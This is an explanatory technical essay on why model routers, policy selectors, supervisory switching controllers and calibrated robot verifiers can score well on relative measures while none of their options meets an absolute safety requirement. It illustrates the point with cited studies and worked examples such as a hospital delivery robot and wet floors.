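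In practice, a penalty will often be partly correlated with the features. If crowded stretches were wet more often than empty ones, least squares would assign part of the wet-floor penalty to crowding. With time as a second feature, the robot might make longer detours to avoid people but still roll through wet floors wherever the corridor was empty. An operator who saw the behaviour change after adding the penalty could easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot had learned to avoid wet floors.

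Developers can try to learn richer features, since the model is guaranteed to have good policies only for rewards in the features' *span*, the set of all their weighted sums. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that learning features simply by predicting the next state makes the features of different states more alike as training goes on, which shrinks the span. They added a training term that keeps the features different from one another, and they report that this method matches or beats more complicated ones. The added term enlarges the span but doesn't ensure that it includes rewards that depend on whether a floor is wet.

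### Poor choices from a good set

When a behavioral foundation model does badly on a new reward, the policy space may lack a good policy, or least squares may have selected the wrong one. To test this, Sikchi and colleagues kept the trained policies fixed and searched for better task vectors, which have a few hundred numbers, compared with millions in the policy network. They ran a simulated robot with a task vector, measured the true reward it collected, and adjusted the vector.

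They tried this with four models on a total of 64 tasks, 45 of which involved controlling a humanoid body. Performance rose by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. One of their two search methods gained about 10% on the simpler robots and 40% on the humanoid in 20 episodes. The better policies were already in the set, so that part of the shortfall was selection error.

Further tests suggested two causes. Searching with the true reward gave better results than searching with the reward reconstructed by least squares, so the reconstruction was partly responsible. But searching old data with the reconstructed reward also improved on the original choice, which shouldn't happen if each policy were already optimal for its own task vector. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this improvement to the difficulty of training so many policies at once.

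The improvements are relative to the first choice, so they don't measure how far the best policy in the set was from the best possible one. The search also needs trials, and for a safety requirement, some of those trials would be violations. The faster search method requires resetting the robot to arbitrary earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in a hospital.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, improve the choice without any trials. They prove that choosing a policy for a reconstructed reward $\hat r$ instead of the true reward $r$ costs at most

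$$\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1\,\lVert\hat r - r\rVert_\infty$$

where $\Delta M$ is the difference between the places the chosen policy visits and those the best policy visits, and the other factor is the largest error in the reward. A badly reconstructed reward is therefore harmless if it still leads the robot to the right places. Least squares reduces only errors in the reward, and because it averages over all recorded states, it can get a few crucial ones wrong in order to fit thousands of ordinary ones slightly better.

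The method starts from the least-squares task vector. It divides the recorded states into those with high and low true reward, then adjusts the vector to widen the difference between the two groups' reconstructed rewards while staying close to the original fit. On nine kinds of navigation and manipulation task, this raised average success from 32.6% to 45.3% for one set of learned features and from 28.7% to 35.1% across five sets. The adjustment took less than 1.5 seconds and did not change the policies.

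On these tasks, the two search methods of Sikchi and colleagues scored 20.8% and 27.7% after 20 episodes each, below plain least squares. The rewards were sparse, so a robot that never reached the goal learned little from its trials. Some tasks remained almost impossible with every method. In the hardest maze seen through a camera, four of the five sets of features had 0% success both before and after the adjustment. The scores alone don't show whether a suitable policy was missing from the set or was there but no method found it.

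Adding more features doesn't reliably help. In one maze, least squares reached 74.3% success with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500, given the same number of reward examples. The improved method reached 87.7% with 50 features and 79.6% with 500. A developer who tries to prepare for everything by adding features may therefore make least squares worse at choosing a policy.

Neither remedy would be reliable for the robot with a single feature. A wet crowded stretch and a dry crowded stretch have the same feature value, so no task vector can give them different rewards, and the method of Tu and colleagues cannot separate them. Searching by trial might do better, because it uses the true reward and one of the policies could happen to keep to dry floors, though nothing in that policy's training would have made this likely.

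### Many models with different flaws

A market may supply variety without anyone planning it. If several companies sell AI models with different biases, the biases might cancel out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a user can do almost as well with many misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned model.

They describe what each party wants with a *utility function*, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every combination of the user's action $a$ and the state of the world $y$. The user's is $u_A$ and provider $i$'s is $U_i$. The main condition is that $u_A$ lies close to the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Specifically, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

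$$\sup_{a,y}\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

so the weighted average, after a constant shift, is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. In the paper's example, drug companies sponsor medical models. Each model wants patients to recover but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every company's gain is another's loss, the biases sum to zero, and the plain average of the models' utilities is exactly the doctor's.

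The theorem closest to ordinary model selection has the providers commit to their models first. The user then evaluates them all and works only with the best. In any *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no provider could gain by changing its model alone, the user's expected utility is at least

$$U^\star - 2\varepsilon$$

where $U^\star$ is what a perfectly aligned model would give. The proof supposes that the user gets less than this:

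1. Any provider could then win the user by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer.
2. In equilibrium no provider gains from doing so, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
3. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore at least as high in the current outcome.
4. That average follows the user's utility to within $\varepsilon$ in both outcomes, so the user can be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off, which contradicts the starting assumption.

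The same bound holds for a user who consults every model, if one aligned model could have led that user to the best action. Collina and colleagues' main result covers users who sometimes pick a slightly worse action, and it adds further error terms.

This guarantee depends on providers changing their models to win users, so it doesn't apply to choosing among finished policies. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge advised by a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two advisers' utilities add up exactly to the judge's, so the convex-hull condition holds perfectly. But each adviser acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor always says "guilty", which gives the judge no information. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for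 half the guilty ones, which is just enough for the judge to acquit. The judge averages 5/3 points, compared with 2 for perfect information. Always convicting would also average 5/3, so the advice doesn't improve the judge's average.

A new requirement changes the user's utility, so the user has to wait for providers to respond, even if the new utility is still close to the convex hull. The user also has to know how well each model meets the requirement, and the theorem assumes they do.

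### Testing the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted combinations of models come closer to a user than any single model does. They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

- *ETHICS* is a collection of moral scenarios. GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 of them in the role of an ordinary person, and these ratings stood in for the user's utility. The same model then rated the scenarios again under 100 rewordings of its instructions, which served as 100 imperfect models. The best combination had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single one.
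- *MovieLens* contains film ratings from real people, and their averages served as the user's utility. Combining 100 reworded versions of a film-rating prompt reduced the error by 71–75%.
- *OpinionQA* contains answers to American opinion surveys. The team compared nine language models with 50 randomly chosen respondents on each panel of questions. On the four panels they plotted, the best non-negative combination consistently came closer to the respondents than the best single model did.

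They also calculated equilibria for small markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a large improvement.

These experiments support the idea that a combination can be closer to a user than its members are, at least on average. Average closeness is not enough for the theorem, because its $\varepsilon$ is a worst-case error, although it can exclude outcomes that would occur neither in equilibrium nor with an aligned model. As with reward models, the average error can be small despite a serious mistake about a single dangerous case.

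The paper's argument that the condition should hold in practice is also fragile. It assumes that each model's utility equals the user's plus independent errors that average out to zero, so that the plain average of enough models gets close to the user's utility. For 10 actions and 100 states, the formula requires about 530 models to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence, far more than the number of companies that train leading models. In the MovieLens test, the plain average of 100 models did worse than the best single one. Averaging should have removed most of the errors if they were independent and centred on zero. The models evidently shared some errors, which isn't surprising, since all 100 were rewordings of one prompt.

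Errors that all models share don't cancel out. Suppose every provider's utility ignores wet floors, so that each model values a wet route and an otherwise identical dry route equally. Every weighted average then does the same. As with features that omit wet floors, if the user values the dry route more by an amount $p$, the average is wrong by at least $p/2$ for one of the two. So

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac p2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\varepsilon \ge p$$

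The theorem's bound on the user's loss is then at least $p$, the entire value of staying dry. Adding models with the same omission doesn't reduce $\varepsilon$. A model that penalises wet floors could reduce $\varepsilon$, even if it is badly biased in other ways, provided the rest of the market offsets those biases.

The ETHICS experiment could not have revealed such an omission, because GPT-4.1 mini played both the user and all 100 models. Any moral consideration that it always fails to account for would be missing from both sides of the comparison and would not add to the measured error.

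## Why can every measurement look good when no available policy is safe?

In the ETHICS experiment, a moral consideration missing from both the user's and the models' ratings would not have increased the measured error. Many ordinary performance measures have a similar weakness. They compare the available options with one another, so they can give a perfect score even when no option meets the requirement.

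Suppose a company has three chat models, Ash, Birch and Cedar. It adopts a new rule and allows at most 1% of replies to break it. Ash breaks the rule on 4% of requests, Birch on 6% and Cedar on 9%. Birch breaks it on every request where Ash does, and Cedar breaks it on every request where Birch does. The company's selector always picks Ash.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The selector and the best single model | 0 |
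| Gap to the oracle | The selector and the best choice for each request | 0 |
| Concordance | The selector's ranking of the models and their actual results | 100% |
| Violation rate | The selector and the 1% limit | 4%, four times too high |

### Regret against the best in the set

*Regret* is how much worse a selector does than the best single option would have done. If $c(i)$ is model $i$'s violation rate and $k_t$ is the model that handles request $t$, the expected regret after $T$ requests is

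$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c(k_t) - \min_i c(i)\big]$$

The selector's average violation rate is therefore

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(k_t) = \min_i c(i) + \frac{R_T}{T}$$

Always choosing Ash gives a regret of zero. A selector that has to learn which model is best will make some poor choices at first, and theorists count it as successful if its average regret per request, $R_T/T$, shrinks towards zero. If its regret is at most $\sqrt T$, its average violation rate is at most 5% after 10,000 requests and 4.1% after a million. As it learns, its violation rate approaches Ash's 4%, which is still four times the limit.

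Research on learning under constraints adds a second measure, the *positive constraint violation*, which sums every excess over the limit $d$:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ c(k_t) - d\big)$$

For this company, $V_T$ is at least $0.03\,T$, or 300 excess violations in 10,000 requests, however well the selector learns. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) and *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) both keep this measure separate from regret. But both assume that some strategy meets every limit with some margin, and they measure regret against the best strategy that meets the limits. With Ash, Birch and Cedar, no strategy meets every limit, so this regret can't be calculated. Using Ash as the comparison instead would give a regret of zero.

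To measure $V_T$, someone has to judge replies against the new rule, including those nobody complained about. For Ash, 300 judged replies would usually be enough. Ash would produce seven or more violations in 300 replies about 96% of the time, while a model with a true violation rate of 1% would do so only about 3% of the time. The count will be too low if the judge, like the verifiers in best-of-N sampling, accepts some bad replies.

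### What router benchmarks call an oracle

A router can beat every single model by choosing separately for each request. Benchmarks therefore compare routers with an *oracle*, an imaginary router that knows every model's result before it chooses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, have the oracle pick a model that answers correctly "if such a model exists". On each dataset, they score a router by its gap to the oracle:

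$$\text{Gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the router}}{\text{accuracy of the oracle}}$$

When every model fails on a question, the router and the oracle both score zero on it, so adding such questions to a dataset doesn't change the gap between them. Li and colleagues also left out datasets on which all their smaller models did poorly. This makes it easier to tell routers apart, but it removes cases in which no router could succeed.

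*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio, dividing a router's accuracy by the highest accuracy its own pool allows. A router that reaches 57% with a pool that allows 60% scores 95%, while one that reaches 85% with a pool that allows 95% scores only 89%. *RouterArena* also reports plain accuracy, which would rank these two routers in the opposite order.

Other scores leave out the same cases. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses concordance, which measures how often the router ranks the correct model higher when one model in a pair answers correctly and the other doesn't. A question that every model fails has no such pairs. The oracle in *R2-Router* (2026) picks the reply with the highest weighted score for quality minus cost, with no minimum quality.

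Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measures the missing quantity directly. It is $\beta$, the share of questions on which every model fails. Any router or vote that returns one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most $1-\beta$. An oracle's gain over the best single model is

$$G = P(\text{best single model is wrong}) - \beta$$

On 330 competition mathematics problems, the best of 67 models was wrong on 16.4%, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2%. Choosing the best model for each problem could therefore reduce the error rate by up to 11.2 percentage points. A team that saw only this last figure would know that better routing could help, but not that 5.2% of the problems would be answered wrongly whichever model the router chose.

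Several other studies report enough data to calculate $\beta$. One of them, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Models | Questions that every model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Josef Chen) | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems (Josef Chen) | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Mixed tests, leading models (Varshney and colleagues) | 11 | 1,374 of 9,662 (14.2%) |
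| Mixed tests, small models (Varshney and colleagues) | 20 | 1,149 of 13,988 (8.2%) |
| Mixed tests (*The Routing Plateau*) | 9 | about 17% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 1.6% |

These tests cover knowledge and reasoning, not safety, and newer models would solve many of the questions. The rows also use different questions, so the small models' 8.2% doesn't mean they are more capable than the leading models.

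Engineers often check how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlate, but these correlations don't determine $\beta$. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent models would. In one such pool, either no model fails or exactly one of the three pairs does, with all four outcomes equally likely. The three models never fail together, so $\beta$ is 0. In another, either all three fail or exactly one does, again with four equally likely outcomes, so $\beta$ is 25%. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the true figure.

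Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. When models got a question on Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Even a statistical certificate may show only that one policy is better than another. *PaSM* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among *merges*, which are models made by averaging the weights of two others in different proportions. It uses a router only if held-out data show, with 95% confidence, that the router beats the best fixed merge. This check is useful protection against bad routers, and PaSM raised the scores of four existing routers by 5.4 to 6.2 points on a 100-point scale. But a router that cut violations from 6% to 4% could earn the same certificate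 while exceeding a 1% limit on violations.

The absolute measure here, $\beta$, costs more to obtain because every model has to answer every question, which means 22,110 graded answers for 67 models and 330 problems. Josef Chen puts the cost of the reported experiments at about $270, but software could grade most of those answers, whereas judging replies to people in distress takes trained staff. The results can also be imprecise. For example, 17 failures in 330 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

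The ceiling is even lower for a router that must choose a model before seeing any reply, as with ChatGPT's September models. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026), Teng-Ruei Chen estimates the difference for 11 open models at 0.4, 3.5 and 5.1 percentage points on three tests.

### High confidence in the nearest wrong candidate

Some selectors keep a probability for each candidate and update it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The probabilities always add up to 1, so evidence against one candidate raises the combined probability of the others, even if every candidate is wrong.

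Take a fair coin, which lands heads with probability 0.5, and a program that considers only two possibilities, 0.6 and 0.9. It starts by treating them as equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$, and each tail multiplies them by $0.4/0.1 = 4$. After five heads and five tails, the odds are

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^5\times 4^5 = \left(\tfrac83\right)^5 \approx 135$$

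so the program is 99.3% confident in 0.6. After ten heads and ten tails it is more than 99.99% confident, and still wrong.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the updated probabilities (the *posterior*) concentrate on the candidates nearest the truth. The measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the candidate. For the fair coin, it is 0.02 for the candidate 0.6 and 0.51 for 0.9. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extend the result to candidates that no finite list of numbers can describe. It isn't automatic in such cases, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples that need extra assumptions.

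If the candidates were 0.4 and 0.6, they would be equally far from the truth and the posterior would never settle on either. Yet at any given time it would usually favour one of them strongly. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads over tails is ordinary, and it would put the odds in favour of 0.6 at about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1.

An absolute check tests whether the favoured candidate predicts the data well, without comparing it with the others. This takes much more data than a comparison does. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would give exactly five heads in ten tosses about 20% of the time, so that result is little reason to reject 0.6. The program would need about 190 tosses to have an 80% chance of rejecting 0.6 at the usual 5% level, and it would have assigned almost all its probability to 0.6 long before then.

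### Tests older than the requirement

The company with Ash, Birch and Cedar at least knew how often each model broke the new rule. Operators often have only tests written before the rule existed, as OpenAI did before it added its tests for emotional reliance.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show how misleading older tests can be. Using judgements of 44 models' replies to harmful requests in seven categories, they picked the model with the least harm on some categories, then measured its harm on the others. The chosen model gave harmful replies in 11.3% of the new cases. When they chose from only two models at a time, the average rate of harmful replies was 23.0%.

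In every group of new categories, at least one of the 44 models had no observed harm, so the pool may have contained a suitable model that testing on the older categories did not identify. However, no single model was harmless in all cases, and the safest gave harmful replies in 3.3% of them. A trained router reduced harm in the new categories from 11.3%, the rate for the model chosen in advance, to 8.2%, which would still be far above a 1% limit.

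A test can also cover the right subject in the wrong format. Josef Chen compared results on the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, there were 10 questions that no model got right. When dozens of models choose among a few options, some will be right by luck, which makes a pool's coverage look better than it is.

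The absolute measure is a new test, written for the new requirement, of every option in the form that users will encounter. It takes experts' time and may delay a launch. It must also measure usefulness, because a model can reduce harm by refusing too much. The lowest-harm model in Bhatti and Vaddina's pool refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Its scoring must also be able to represent the requirement, unlike the robot features that reduced a wet-floor penalty to zero.

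### Rare situations inside a good average

A pool can meet a limit on average and still fail everyone in a particular situation. Suppose all of a company's models break a rule whenever a user mentions a certain medicine, which happens in 0.5% of requests, and break it in 0.2% of other requests. The overall violation rate is

$$0.005\times 1 + 0.995\times 0.002 \approx 0.7\%$$

All the models meet a 1% limit, but none is safe for people who ask about that medicine. Failures in rarer situations affect the overall rate even less. If ChatGPT failed on every message with possible signs of psychosis or mania, its overall failure rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points.

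*RouterArena* groups its questions by how many of 42 models answer them correctly. Most routers exceed 89% accuracy on the easy questions but often fall below 10% on the hard ones, which at most four of the 42 models get right. These groups help in analysing results, but an operator can't use them to recognise a hard request when it arrives. A safety limit needs groups based on something visible in advance, such as the topic.

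The absolute measure is the violation rate in each situation, and the limit applies to the worst one. The 299 clean trials needed to certify a 1% limit must all come from that situation. If it makes up 0.5% of traffic, collecting that many at random takes about 60,000 requests. For 20 situations, an operator would need nearly 6,000 judged replies from each model. Writing the cases deliberately takes fewer requests than waiting for them to appear, but it works only for situations somebody has thought of.

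## How can a system tell that none of its options is adequate?

Testing each model in a pool against an absolute limit can show before launch that none is adequate. A running system has to work this out from what it observes, and to report it, the system needs an output other than its usual choice of a model.

### Switching control and the feasibility assumption

The problem is decades old in *switching control*, where a program called a supervisor chooses among ready-made controllers for a machine (the *plant*) that the engineers don't fully understand. A controller *stabilises* the plant if commands and disturbances of limited size never make its signals grow without limit.

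Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, use a very simple plant. Its output $y$ runs away from zero unless a control signal $u$ pushes it back, much as an upright pole tips over:

$$\dot y = y + u, \qquad u = C\,(r-y)$$

Here $\dot y$ is the rate at which the output changes, $r$ is the *reference* the output should follow, and $C$ is the strength of the controller. When $r$ is zero, $\dot y = (1-C)\,y$, so the output shrinks if $C$ is above 1 and grows if it is below 1. The supervisor has two controllers, with $C=2$ and $C=0.5$, and only the first stabilises the plant.

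Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov (2005), in *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*, call a problem *feasible* if at least one candidate meets the stability and performance goals. They assume feasibility, but not that anyone knows which candidate meets the goals. In a feasible problem, a single candidate provides behavioural coverage. The pair 2 and 0.5 is feasible. With 0.8 and 0.5, the output grows under both candidates, so the pair isn't feasible and switching between them can't help.

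### How the supervisor chooses

Connecting every controller to see what happens could wreck the machine. *Unfalsified control* avoids some of this by judging controllers on data that another controller produced:

1. The supervisor records the control signal $u$ and the output $y$.
2. For each candidate, it calculates the *fictitious reference*, which is the command that would have made that candidate produce exactly this $u$. In the example, it is $\tilde r_i = u/C_i + y$.
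3. It gives each candidate a cost based on how large the signals were compared with that command.
4. It switches to the cheapest candidate if the active controller's cost is higher by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The margin is called *hysteresis*, and it keeps the supervisor from flipping back and forth between two similar controllers. A common cost is

$$V_i(t) = \max_{\tau\le t}\frac{\lVert u\rVert_\tau^2 + \lVert \tilde r_i - y\rVert_\tau^2}{\lVert\tilde r_i\rVert_\tau^2+\alpha}$$

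where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\tau^2$ adds up the square of a signal until time $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the maximum, a controller's cost can never fall.

Suppose the problem is feasible, and the cost of any connected controller that fails to stabilise the plant eventually grows without limit. With some further technical conditions, Stefanovic and colleagues prove that the supervisor stops switching and the system is stable. The final controller's cost is at most $V^\star + \varepsilon$, where $V^\star$ is the worst cost that the best stabilising candidate could ever incur. For $N$ candidates, the number of switches is at most

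$$N\,\frac{V^\star - V_0}{\varepsilon}$$

where $V_0$ is the lowest cost at the start.

If no candidate stabilises the plant, $V^\star$ is infinite and neither bound gives a finite limit. This happens with the pair 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose the reference is zero and a small disturbance starts the output moving. Under the 0.5 controller, the output doubles every 1.4 seconds and that controller's cost climbs. On the same data, the cost of the 0.8 controller levels off near 4.6, so the supervisor switches to it. The output now doubles every 3.5 seconds, and the cost of the 0.8 controller climbs until it passes the highest cost recorded for the 0.5 controller. The supervisor then switches back, and the cycle never ends. Every switch follows the rule, because the rule only compares the controllers' costs with each other.

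An absolute limit on cost would let a supervisor detect that none of its controllers is adequate. Dehghani and colleagues discuss discarding every controller whose cost exceeds some level $\gamma$. If none remains, the supervisor can signal that no controller has met the standard. They mention this outcome as a danger of choosing $\gamma$ badly, and a rough start can indeed push a good controller over the limit. They also report that Safonov, who helped develop the method, told them that engineers don't fix $\gamma$ in advance but set it afterwards to the final controller's final cost. A limit set that way can never raise an alarm, because the final controller always meets it.

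### A bad controller can stay connected

Even when the problem is feasible, the supervisor may do a lot of damage before it settles. Dehghani and colleagues started their example with the stabilising controller connected and a sine-wave reference. In the long run, the formula gives that controller a cost of 5 and the destabilising one a cost of 2. The supervisor therefore disconnected the stabilising controller after five seconds, the earliest it could switch.

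The bad controller's cost was low because the supervisor had never connected it. While the good controller keeps $u$ and $y$ small, the bad one's calculated cost can stay small forever. Its instability becomes visible only when it is connected and the signals start to grow.

How long this takes depends on where the plant starts:

| Starting output | Time with the bad controller connected | Largest control signal in that time |
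|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 seconds | 4 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | about 7,500 |
| 120 | 35 seconds | about 1.2 million |

If the system starts far from zero, the good controller gets a poor record, which the maximum in the formula never erases. The supervisor then keeps the bad controller until its record is even worse. Engineers can bound this delay if they know the range of possible starting points and fix the minimum time between switches, but no single bound covers every case. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that the system will eventually settle but doesn't limit what happens to the machine before then.

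A poor choice of cost function can make the error permanent. Stefanovic and colleagues simulated a supervisor choosing among three controllers, only one of which stabilised the plant. With a cost function based on recent and accumulated tracking errors, the supervisor switched from the stabilising controller to a destabilising one and stayed there. With a cost function that met the theorem's conditions, it started with a destabilising controller and switched to the stabilising one. An engineer who watched only the growing output in the failed run could easily have blamed the set of controllers, when the fault was in the supervisor.

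The assumption gets stronger if the plant can change. *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants* (Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues, 2013) requires at least one suitable candidate for every condition the plant may enter, and the changes must be rare or slow. The supervisor also periodically discards old records, because otherwise a controller's poor performance before a change would count against it permanently. The delivery robot's set would need an adequate style for each kind of floor, not just dry floors, and the selector would need time to recognise each change.

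### Finite-time results

The classical theorems don't limit how long it takes to find the right controller. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) gives a time limit for plants with linear dynamics. Each of the $N$ controllers comes with a model of the plant it suits. The supervisor runs one controller for a fixed period, then checks whether the outputs fit that controller's model. The matching controller passes almost every time. A destabilising controller fails at least 40% of the time, and a stabilising controller with the wrong model fails at least half the time.

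The supervisor favours controllers with good records but keeps returning to those it has tried least. After a number of steps that grows as $N\log^2 N$, it commits to the controller it has used most, which with high probability is the matching one. In the worst case, the signals grow exponentially with the number of test periods. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable when the only way to judge a controller is to run it.

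The proof assumes that one of the $N$ models is the true plant. If none is, the supervisor still commits to a controller. An operator could use the supervisor's records as an alarm and refuse to commit to any controller that has not passed ten periods in a row. A destabilising controller would do so at most $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, of the time, while a controller that passes 99% of periods would do so 90% of the time. However, the 40% failure rate behind the first figure is proved only for plants in the collection, and a bad controller might pass more often on some other plant.

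Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Supervisory Switching Control via Graph-Structured Model Evaluation*, speed up the search by testing several models on the same stretch of data. In a simulation with 21 controllers, all but one of which destabilised the plant, the output peaked at about 3,300 with this method, compared with 6,600 with their earlier method and 10,000 with a classical supervisor.

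In that simulation, one period was enough to test all 21 models, so all 21 might fail at once if the plant resembled none of them. The method gives each controller a weight, reduces it when that controller's model fails, and divides it by the total weight to get the probability of using that controller next. If all 21 models fail together, all the weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the division and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The evidence of a coverage gap is lost, as it was for the program whose only hypotheses about a fair coin were that it lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.9.

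### A robot with a "none of these" option

The robot system of Yuan and colleagues includes the missing output. It works in five steps:

1. The policy proposes ten plans.
2. A learned simulator, or *world model*, predicts what each plan would do, and a vision-language model describes each result in a sentence.
3. The system merges plans with the same description and adds "none of these" to the list.
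4. A verifier gives each option a probability of being right.
5. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.

Verifiers tend to be overconfident, so the team changed how theirs arrives at its probabilities. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten plans use the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the verifier strongly favours those plans. The team has it list the possible meanings $\theta$ of the instruction first, then judge the options under each one:

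$$P(y) = \sum_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

If there is a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, in which case none of the plans is right, "none of these" gets a probability of about 10%.

The threshold comes from *conformal calibration*, which uses past cases with known answers. People label every right option at every step, and a task has two or three steps. Each case then gets a score:

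$$\kappa = 1 - \min_i\,\min_{y\in Y_i^*} P(y\mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is what the verifier sees at step $i$ and $Y_i^*$ is the set of right options. The score is high if the verifier gave any right option a low probability at any step.

The team used 80 calibration cases and a target of 85%. The threshold $\hat q$ is then the 69th smallest score, because $81\times 0.85$ rounds up to 69. In a new case, the shortlist $C(x)$ contains every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$, and

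$$P\big(Y^*\subseteq C(x)\big)\ge 0.85$$

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 80, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 69 is 69/81, or 85.2%.

The robot's response depends on the shortlist. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8, so that an option needs a probability of at least 0.2:

| Left bin | Right bin | None of these | Response |
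|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Act: use the left bin |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Ask which bin the user means |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Collect corrections and retrain |

The robot also asks the user when its shortlist contains both a plan and "none of these". It adds the user's answer to the instruction and checks again. When only "none of these" remains, a person steers the arm with a hand controller to correct one of the plans. The team then trains a small additional network to predict the difference between the corrections and the policy's own actions. The system applies this network to only half of the plans it samples later, so that the policy keeps its old skills.

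### How well it worked

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 40 cases, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones. In one task, a real arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. On clear instructions, the calibrated system succeeded 85% of the time before any retraining. The results for the 20 ambiguous instructions were:

| System | Succeeded | Rightly asked for help | Asked needlessly | Acted and failed |
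|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated verifier | 50% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 65% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Calibrated, after retraining | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The last column matters most for safety because it counts the trials in which the robot confidently did the wrong thing. Calibration cut these from eight to two. After retraining there were four, and the robot no longer asked for help in any failed trial. The difference between two and four could easily be chance, but a higher success rate doesn't guarantee fewer such failures.

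The team also compared the human effort each method needed, measured as the share of steps on which a person intervened. In HG-DAgger, a person watches and decides when to intervene. EnsembleDAgger requests help when several copies of the policy differ on the next action.

| Task | Calibrated system | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
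| Simulated nut on peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Disagreement among the copies is a poor sign of a coverage gap, because they may disagree about how to pick up a cup when every way would work. The comparison counts a question as a single step of intervention, which slightly favours the calibrated system, but it leaves out the time a person spends watching under HG-DAgger.

### What the 85% covers

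The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the errors may be concentrated in those where the policy is incapable. Suppose these make up 10% of cases. A verifier that picked a bad plan in every one of them would use up only 10 of the permitted 15 percentage points of error. The calibration set included such cases only when the policy happened to produce no suitable plan for a clear instruction, so it wasn't designed to measure them separately.

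The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets. With eighty cases, the true figure for any particular set would usually be between about 77% and 92%. The proof also assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions leave nothing out. Coverage was slightly below target on the block and nut tasks, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of simulating precise contact.

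The most important condition is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The team met this condition by drawing the test instructions from the same list it had used for calibration. The condition can fail when a new requirement is added, even if everything the robot sees stays the same, because the requirement changes which answers are right.

Suppose the hospital calibrates its delivery robot this way and then bans driving on wet floors. In 30% of cases, every plan now crosses a wet floor, so the right answer is "none of these". If the verifier has no information about the ban, it may give that answer a probability of 0.02, far below the threshold of 0.2. Coverage then falls from 85% to about 60%, and in all the new errors the robot drives onto a wet floor with high confidence.

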